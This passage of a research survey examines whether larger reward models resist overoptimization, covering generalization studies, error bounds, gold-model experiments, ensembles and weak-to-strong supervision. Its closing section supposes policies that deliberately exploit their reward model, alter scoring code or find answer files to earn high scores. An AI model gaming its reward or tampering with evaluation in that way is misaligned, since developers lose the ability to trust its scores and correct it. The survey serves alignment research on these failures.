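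The researchers wrote that misleading answer themselves, while the reward model had trained only on model-generated responses, so the answer was probably unlike anything in its training data. The labels may also have contributed, since Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

### From easy problems to hard ones

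Experts can often grade easy tasks reliably when they can't grade hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on easy mathematics and programming problems and used them on hard ones. For mathematics, they used competition problems with five difficulty levels. They labeled solutions to the three easiest levels and tested on all five. The labels marked steps or final answers as correct or incorrect, so these reward models did not learn from comparisons.

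For programming, Sun and colleagues trained policies and reward models with 7 and 34 billion parameters on introductory problems only. Each policy wrote up to 16 programs per problem, and a reward model of the same size picked one. The table shows how often at least one of 16 programs passed every test, and how often the selected program did:

| Test problems | 7B: any program correct | 7B: selected program correct | 34B: any program correct | 34B: selected program correct |
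|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 introductory | 39.0% | 19.0% | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| 300 interview | 9.3% | 5.0% | 18.3% | 10.7% |
| 100 competition | 6.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Dividing the selected figure by the "any" figure gives a rough measure of how often the reward model found a correct program when one existed. The smaller reward model scored 49% on introductory problems, the kind it had trained on, and 54% on the harder interview problems, so it did about as well on both. The larger one scored 68% on introductory problems and 58% on interview problems. Only six or eight competition problems had a correct program, which is too few to compare.

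The larger pair of models solved more than twice as many interview problems, but most of that improvement came from the policy, which wrote a correct program about twice as often. By this measure, the larger reward model's advantage was greater on the familiar problems than on the harder ones. Even that advantage may be partly due to the larger policy, because it is easier to pick a correct program from a batch that contains several than from a batch that contains one.

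To separate the effects of reward-model size and policy size, Sun and colleagues paired models of different sizes in the mathematics experiment. The 34-billion-parameter reward model significantly improved the 7-billion-parameter policy, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model still improved the 34-billion-parameter policy. So a smaller reward model trained on easy problems can help a larger policy with hard ones. But the two pairings use different policies, so comparing them doesn't isolate how much the larger reward model adds.

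Training a policy on the reward model's scores was less reliable than using the scores to select answers. Sun and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on easy and hard problems, with the reward model as the only source of reward on the hard ones. Accuracy on hard test problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, while PPO on easy problems alone, with rewards for correct final answers, reached 14.1%. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the policy solved about seven more than it did before training and about two more than the one trained on easy problems alone.

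The result also depended on the algorithm. With a different set of training data, a version of DPO that repeatedly generates and compares new solutions reached 16.0% on hard problems after training on only easy ones, but 10.7% after training on both. PPO trained on both reached 16.0%.

Mathematics is probably a favorable case. Hard problems often take more steps than easy ones, but many of the steps are similar, so a reward model that can check individual steps has already learned much of what it needs to score hard problems. An expert who wants to go from grading short reports to grading research proposals may find less overlap.

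### When the usual answer is wrong

A wider set of tests shows where a larger base model helps with new tasks. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of datasets, using LLaMA-style base models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons set a clearly good response against a clearly bad one, and ChatGPT wrote many of them.

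In some pairs, the test task was very different from the training task. A 30-billion-parameter reward model trained on Python programming was right on 84% of comparisons about US history. Another, trained on easy visual pattern puzzles, was right on 75% of much harder ones.

Other pairs tested for specific mistakes. One prompt is an instruction to name a barking animal without using capital letters, even though a capitalized answer would earn $100. After ordinary training on instructions and responses, reward models often gave the disobedient response to prompts like this a higher score. They also tended to give higher scores to answers that repeated common misconceptions.

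Accuracy improved with model size on tasks that were very different from the labeled ones, but on average it did not improve on tests for specific mistakes. An evaluation that only changes the topic could therefore make a larger base model look more reliable on new tasks than it is.

Clymer and colleagues looked for an explanation in pretraining. They compared the reward models with a rule that needs no fine-tuning, which is to prefer the response to which the base model assigns a higher probability. The 30-billion-parameter reward model matched this rule on 70% of test comparisons but matched the correct labels on only 66%. Its mistakes also overlapped more with the rule's than smaller reward models' mistakes did.

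This pattern would explain both results. A larger base model is better at predicting what people usually write, which helps when the usual answer is right but can mislead the reward model when the instruction calls for something unusual. Clymer and colleagues did not establish the cause, though. If the reward models had learned the rule from their training comparisons, those trained on data where the rule worked well should have followed it more closely, but this was only weakly true.

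The reward models failed mainly because fine-tuning on the original task did not lead them to use abilities the base model already had. On the 15 most difficult pairs, Clymer and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning on the original task improved on the probability rule by only 4%, whereas a reward model that used all its ability would have improved on it by about 48%. When they fine-tuned on the new task itself, accuracy averaged 94%, which shows that the base model could make the right distinctions.

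### Does a larger base model narrow the gap?

The clearest evidence that larger reward models can narrow the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar data comes from video. *SoliReward* (2025) compared models with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Going from 1 to 8 billion raised accuracy by up to 5 points on unfamiliar data, but only modestly on familiar data. Going from 8 to 14 billion added little, and on unfamiliar data the scores of good and bad videos moved closer together. The paper suggests that the largest model may have overfitted its training data.

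*RewardDance* (2025) trained image reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Their accuracy on familiar data did not rise consistently with size, especially between 1 and 4 billion parameters, but larger reward models still led to better images after optimization. The paper concludes that accuracy on unfamiliar data is the more important measure. In both studies, a developer who looked only at familiar data would have underestimated the benefit of a larger model.

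Increasing model size helped less when the training data offered a shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined reward models that judge text about images and can learn to rely on the text alone. The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate overall than the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, but all three did poorly on some difficult shifts between training and test datasets. Reweighting the training examples to discourage the shortcut raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. The largest model therefore had the most ability that training without reweighting had left unused.

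Superficial changes cause similar problems for text-only reward models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased the comparisons in RewardBench, added typos or changed the formatting, without changing which response was better. In the original mathematics comparisons, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the incorrect one under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

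Wu and colleagues tested ten highly ranked reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found this weakness in both small and large models. The models also differed in training data and method, so this was not a controlled test of size. In a separate experiment, they trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat comparisons, this training cut the loss of accuracy from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the original comparisons fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

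Large general-purpose language models don't necessarily judge unfamiliar preferences much better than small reward models. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether reward models generalize across diverse preferences. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, prompted to judge responses, was 69.8% accurate on pairs. The best reward model with a scalar head had 8 billion parameters, was 70.0% accurate, and ranked responses much more consistently. Its specialized training may have made up for its smaller size, so the result doesn't show how well a 235-billion-parameter reward model with the same training would do.

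Fine-tuning may remove some of what makes a larger base model useful on new tasks. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a reward model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters on half of a preference dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those labels. They then tested both models on datasets from other sources meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. The larger model was trained on imperfect labels, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of its size.

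The larger model's lead on the dataset it was trained on did not predict its lead on other datasets. With ordinary training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the larger Qwen model beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that data but by only 0.5 points on another safety dataset.

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning replaced broadly useful features with ones specific to the training data. To prevent this, they kept a frozen copy of the base model and penalized the reward model for moving its hidden states away from the copy's:

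$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,\overline{(h-h_{\text{base}})^2}.$$

Here $h$ and $h_{\text{base}}$ are the hidden states of the reward model and the frozen copy, the bar denotes an average over the response's tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In one case, for reward models trained on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the larger model's lead on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.6 to 4.4 points.

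The penalty did not always work. A larger Qwen model trained with it on the HelpSteer3 dataset scored 0.3 points higher than its teacher on that dataset and 4.7 points higher on UltraFeedback, but 2.6 points lower on Anthropic's helpfulness data. All three datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness, so a developer can't assume that a larger reward model will be better on another dataset, even one meant to measure the same quality.

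### Why a low average error guarantees little

A reward model can have a very low average error on the labeled distribution and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that gold rewards run from 0 to 1 and the policy writes three kinds of answers:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99.8% | 0.2 to 0.8 | Same as gold |
| Brilliant proof | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
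| Convincing but false proof | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong only about false proofs, so its average error is 0.001 and its held-out accuracy is at least 99.8%. But a policy that writes only false proofs would earn the highest possible proxy reward and a gold reward of zero. Its KL divergence from the initial policy would be only $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

A better optimization method can't fix this, because the brilliant proofs and the false ones have the same score. A method that happened to favor the brilliant ones would fail if the labels in the last two rows were swapped, since the scores would stay the same. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this idea in a proof that gives the same top score to a group of rare responses, then places the true reward on the part of the group that the method chooses least.

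The possible damage grows with the distance that the policy moves. If an error of size $\delta$ affects a share $s$ of the initial policy's responses, it adds $s\delta^2$ to the mean squared error. A mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ therefore allows an error as large as

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}=\varepsilon\,e^{K/2},$$

where $K=\log(1/s)$ is the KL divergence of a policy that writes only the affected responses. In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001 and $s$ is 0.001, so $\delta$ can be 1, the whole range of the reward. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on these responses, the mean squared error would have to be 100 times smaller.

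Halving the mean squared error allows $K$ to grow by only $\log 2$, or 0.7 nats, before the same damage is possible. For best-of-n, that is about one doubling of n. If a larger base model reduced only the average error, the guarantee would therefore cover very little extra optimization. Gao and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from size, which suggests that real errors are usually less damaging than the worst case.

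*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, for any method that relies on the reward model's scores, the guaranteed quality of the result depends on coverage as well as the reward model's average error. Coverage is how likely the initial policy is to produce the responses that a good policy would give. A low average error rules out large mistakes about good responses only when the initial policy produces them often.

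With real reward models too, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality.

Even this weak guarantee does not apply to episodes from a new task. If long reports never occur among the labeled episodes, for example, $s$ is zero and the formula puts no limit on the error. Any confidence in the scores has to come from what the base model learned in pretraining and from tests on the new task.

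### What a few more labels could measure

An expert can estimate a reward model's accuracy on each kind of episode by labeling a small sample of that kind. With 100 random comparisons, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points. A sample of this size is too small to detect a slight decline, but it is large enough to detect a drop from 75% on short reports to 55% on long ones. If the expert might also find long reports harder to judge, a second expert should label some of the same pairs.

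Comparing two sizes of reward model takes fewer labels, because the expert only needs to judge the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose a developer scores 2,000 unlabeled pairs with both models and they disagree on 400. The expert labels 100 of these, chosen at random, and the larger model is right on 62. Its advantage in accuracy is then

$$0.2\times(0.62-0.38)=0.048,$$

or 4.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Measuring the same difference from random pairs would take about five times as many labels, because the models agree on four pairs out of five. Repeating this for familiar, optimized and new-task episodes would show whether the larger base model narrows the gap or improves all three equally.

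On optimized episodes, the expert should compare the optimized policy's responses with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. The reward model's scores predict how often the expert will prefer the optimized response. If the predicted rate is 80% and the expert prefers it in only 55 of 100 comparisons, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the reward model is overrating the optimized policy.

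Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If an expert checks 300 random responses and finds no serious flaw, up to about 1% of responses could still have one. At that rate, best-of-1,000 sampling would include about ten flawed candidates. Labeling the responses that the reward model scores highest is better, since further optimization will favor them.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know which episodes are unfamiliar. Bai and colleagues found that methods for detecting unusual inputs could reject most strange and harmful requests with few or no examples of harmful ones. A similar detector could pick out unfamiliar episodes for an expert to label.

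New tasks are the hardest to check because the expert may be unable to judge them, and wrong labels would make the measurement misleading. Clymer and colleagues propose testing on similar changes for which reliable answers exist. For example, a developer could hide the answers to some hard problems, train the reward model on easy ones, and see how well it judges the hard ones. Small models can help identify the risky changes with less compute. Across the 69 pairs of datasets, the 30-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the 13-billion-parameter model's and at 0.74 with the 3-billion-parameter model's.

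When the expert can judge the new task, the labels can also improve the reward model. Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 examples of each new task to estimate their reward models' capabilities, and accuracy came close to 100% on most tasks. Their comparisons were clearer than most human preferences, so a developer should expect a smaller gain. The expert should also keep some of the new labels out of training to test whether the reward model has improved.

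## What experiments with a model in place of human judges leave untested

Much of the evidence that larger reward models withstand more optimization comes from experiments in which a gold reward model replaces the human judges. This makes precise measurement practical, but it doesn't capture human judges' mistakes or any flaws that the gold and proxy models share.

### The gap between labels and intentions

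Gao and colleagues would have needed about 9,600 human comparisons to estimate how often people prefer one policy's responses to another's with a margin of error of 1 percentage point. Measuring ten points on each of eight curves this precisely would have taken about 770,000 comparisons, more than eight times the number used to train each proxy. A gold model can score all the responses at little cost, and it always gives the same response the same score.

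The gold score is also correct by definition, whereas a human label is only evidence of what the judge wants. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They consider this gap between labels and intentions the main limitation of their work.

With human judges, the error in a proxy score has two parts:

$$\text{proxy}-\text{intended}=(\text{proxy}-\text{labels})+(\text{labels}-\text{intended}).$$

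Experiments with a gold model measure only the difference between the proxy's score and the score that would best reproduce the judges' choices. A larger base model can reduce that difference, but it can't make the judges' choices reflect what they actually want.

The two invented reward models from the best-of-n example show why this matters. The small one had $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, and the large one had $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$. Suppose the judges' mistakes lower the intended reward by a further $0.1d^2$ in both cases:

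| Reward model (invented) | Best n for gold reward | Peak gold reward | Best n for intended reward | Peak intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Large | 570,000 | 1.23 | 57 | 0.61 |

The large model is still better, but its advantage at the peak shrinks from 0.78 to 0.31. A developer who trusted the gold curve would also sample far too many responses. With 60,000 samples, the large model's gold reward is 1.21, but its intended reward is 0.21.

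### Flaws that the gold and proxy models share

Gao and colleagues built their gold and proxy models from the same GPT-3 family and warn that similarities between reward models could prevent their results from carrying over to human judges. Suppose the gold model overrates confident but false answers by 1 point, and that a small proxy learns half of this bias from the gold model's labels while a large proxy learns all of it. As the proxy grows, its error on these answers falls from 0.5 points to zero relative to the gold model but rises from 0.5 points to 1 relative to the truth.

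Reward models can share flaws because they share pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each base model into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per task at each size.

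On ordinary held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models disagreed much more about responses chosen by best-of-n. When one reward model selected a response, others from the same pretraining run scored it significantly higher than those from different runs. Given the same batch of 16 responses, two reward models from different runs disagreed on the best one more than half the time. These differences persisted at all three sizes.

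Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the split-half test used by Bai and colleagues may understate how much the policy exploits reward-model errors, because the reward models trained on the two halves shared their pretraining data.

A gold model trained on the same preference data as the proxies may also miss some overoptimization, even if it is larger than they are. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies first with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, then with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse.

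### Biases from the base model

A gold model from another family can reveal some of these shared flaws. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares how ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships.

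The difference did not come only from the preference data. Christian and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The difference narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 comparisons from one dataset. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000.

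A larger base model may make such biases stronger. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that instruction-tuned Llama models (up to 70 billion parameters) and Gemma models (up to 27 billion) gave to "Freedom" and "Love", and found that the gap between the families generally grew with size. But these were language models, and Christian and colleagues did not repeat their controlled reward-model training at larger sizes, so training on more comparisons might still remove the larger gap.

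Choosing a model from a different family doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes are more alike when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so the result doesn't rise merely because both models are often right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty did little to explain the trend.

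Both studies tested language models on questions with known answers, so their results may not hold for scalar reward models. If they do hold, a large gold model and a large proxy from different families would be less independent than two small ones.

### What an ensemble can correct

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. If each of $k$ models has an error with variance $v$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the error in their average score has variance

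$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its original value. Adding more models cannot bring it below 50%, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built ensembles of five from the same base model and the same comparisons. Only the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the training data differed. Besides averaging the scores, the researchers tried two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

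$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is one model's score, $\bar r$ is the average and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some experiments, 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between judges. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization in best-of-n selection, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. For the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

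For PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do so, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer can combine them with a larger base model.

These results look better than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data and compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five reward models came from different pretraining runs, and in the other they differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often the larger T5 reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the initial policy, using 3-billion-parameter reward models and average scores:

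| Reward model used for best-of-n | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning runs | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Different fine-tuning runs accounted for 2 points of the improvement, and different pretraining runs added another 2.7. In reinforcement learning, scores from the larger T5 model fell most often when the policy trained against a single reward model. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, these scores fell only with the smallest reward models.

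Building such an ensemble takes a lot of compute because it requires several pretrained base models. The models' scores also need to be comparable, but a reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing how well it fits the data. The lowest or median score in the ensemble could therefore reflect these arbitrary constants instead of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

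The most visible flaws remained even when the reward models in an ensemble came from different pretraining runs. After training for helpfulness against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Training on summary preferences doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the policy to leave out numbers.

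All the reward models favored these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but poorly far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a heavily optimized response is good.

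### Random mistakes and consistent mistakes

The 25% of labels that Coste and colleagues flipped were random errors, but human judges also make consistent errors, such as preferring a polished answer to a correct one. If a judge mislabels a quarter of the comparisons at random, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will have a held-out accuracy of only 75%, because a quarter of the test labels are wrong. If the judge mislabels a quarter of them by always making the same recognizable mistake, a reward model that learns the mistake can reach 100% held-out accuracy while ranking a quarter of the pairs incorrectly.

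Training on more comparisons helps average out a judge's random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. A larger base model might be less prone to learning the consistent mistakes if pretraining has made the correct distinction easier to learn than the judge's bias.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small models as unreliable supervisors for larger ones. For reward modeling, they trained a small model on half of a set of human comparisons from ChatGPT's development, then used it to label the other half. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. As a ceiling, they trained another model of the student's size on human labels. They measured how much of the gap the student recovered:

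$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{student accuracy}-\text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy}-\text{supervisor accuracy}}.$$

Reward modeling gave the worst results of the three kinds of task they tried:

| Task | Recovery | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases where the student was only a little stronger | Recovery fell |
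| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Recovery rose or stayed roughly constant |

At a constant recovery rate of 10%, most of the benefit of a larger base model is lost. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate and two students would reach 70% and 80% if trained on good labels. Trained on the supervisor's labels, they reach 61% and 62%, so the larger student's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 1.

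Some of the loss came from the student learning its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on human labels often rose and then fell within one pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak raised recovery by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak required the human labels that the experiment was supposed to do without.

Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by first training the student to predict the text of the prompts and responses in the comparisons, ignoring which response people preferred. This raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and combining it with stopping training at the best point brought recovery to about 30% to 40%. A developer with unreliable labels may therefore get more from a large base model by first training it on relevant text.

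### Do larger models copy fewer mistakes?

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less often with their supervisors' errors, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. This suggests that size can offer some protection against wrong labels. But the students still learned some of the errors, and the low recovery in reward modeling shows that the protection was limited.

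A large model may also copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's, which can be arbitrary, because pretraining text contains many examples of how people think and what they find convincing. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human judgments much better than the student models in their experiments represented a small model's judgments. A larger reward model could then predict a judge's answers more accurately without getting better at telling whether they are right.

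The experiment may also overstate how well large students learn from imperfect labels, because their pretraining text probably contained good human judgments about similar tasks. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out with such labels. The experiment also used the human comparisons as ground truth, so the results don't show whether a student could correct the human judges' mistakes.

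Recovery figures from newer models can be misleading. Le and colleagues, who also trained larger reward models on smaller ones' labels, often found accuracy close to the ceiling on the original dataset, and in one case reported a recovery of 1,537.5%. This can happen when the supervisor is already almost as good as the ceiling. For example, if the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.1% and the student scores 71.5%, recovery is 1,500% although the student gained only 1.5 points. The student with the 1,537.5% recovery also did slightly worse than its supervisor when transferred to another safety dataset. Accuracy in percentage points on several datasets is more informative here.

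Recent theory helps explain why the student inherits only some of the supervisor's errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes linear regression with many features, where the student can filter out noise in features it doesn't learn but directly inherits the supervisor's errors in those it does. The student can also learn less from the labels when the supervisor's judgments leave out features the student could have used.

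A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the resulting reward model's quality. Suppose one judge makes random mistakes on 25% of comparisons, and another always prefers the wrong answer on a particular 15%. With enough data, a reward model could learn a perfect ranking from the first judge's labels, but one that fully learned the second judge's bias would still be wrong 15% of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified student with several supervisors. Weighting the supervisors by their own errors, without considering which errors the student will inherit, can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

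Some training methods may reduce the damage. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and unlabeled data with systematic biases. Its method first trains the student on the supervisor's labels as usual, then retrains it on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. This consistently improved on ordinary training. Burns and colleagues tried the same kind of loss without selecting examples and found no improvement, so the gains may come from the selection. A student that has learned the bias thoroughly can still be confident in wrong answers.

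Preserving what the base model learned, as Le and colleagues tried to do with their penalty, may also preserve its biases. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly in their values after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Another team had trained these models with a method for preserving the base model's abilities. Christian and colleagues suspect that the method also preserved the base models' biases, though they did not test this separately.

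An experiment with a gold model could measure the effect of consistent labeling mistakes. Researchers could change the gold labels so that the longer response wins whenever the two gold scores are close, train proxies of several sizes on the changed labels, and use the original gold model to score policies optimized against each proxy. If larger proxies learned the length bias more faithfully, their advantage over smaller ones would shrink or disappear as optimization increased.

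### Policies that manipulate their scores

Adversarial Goodhart differs from ordinary overoptimization in that the policy deliberately exploits the way developers score it. Gao and colleagues thought their own policies were too weak to do this. They warned that their scaling laws might stop holding once policies are capable of it, and that the change could be abrupt.

Such a change might not move the policy far from the initial one. Suppose 0.1% of the initial policy's responses use a trick that fools the reward model. If that share rises to 10% and the policy otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is only about 0.37 nats. A developer who relied on a curve measured with weaker policies would consider that distance safe.

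A larger reward model might recognize more of these tricks, but its advantage could depend on how capable it is relative to the policy. This makes it especially risky to extrapolate the earlier result that policy size barely affects overoptimization.

Manipulation can also target the system around the reward model. A policy that can run programs might alter the scoring code or find a file containing the correct answers. This would make high scores meaningless, but it would not show that the reward model ranks ordinary responses badly. The developer would need to secure the scoring system, and a larger base model wouldn't help. If the policy instead wrote a manipulative response that the reward model overrated, the error would be in the reward model itself, and developers could test whether larger ones also overrate that response.

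Burns and colleagues tested reward models trained on unreliable labels for accuracy on comparisons, but did not train policies against them. Their experiments therefore don't show whether these reward models would withstand optimization. They list this as a question for future work, including for reward models that recover most of the accuracy lost to bad labels.
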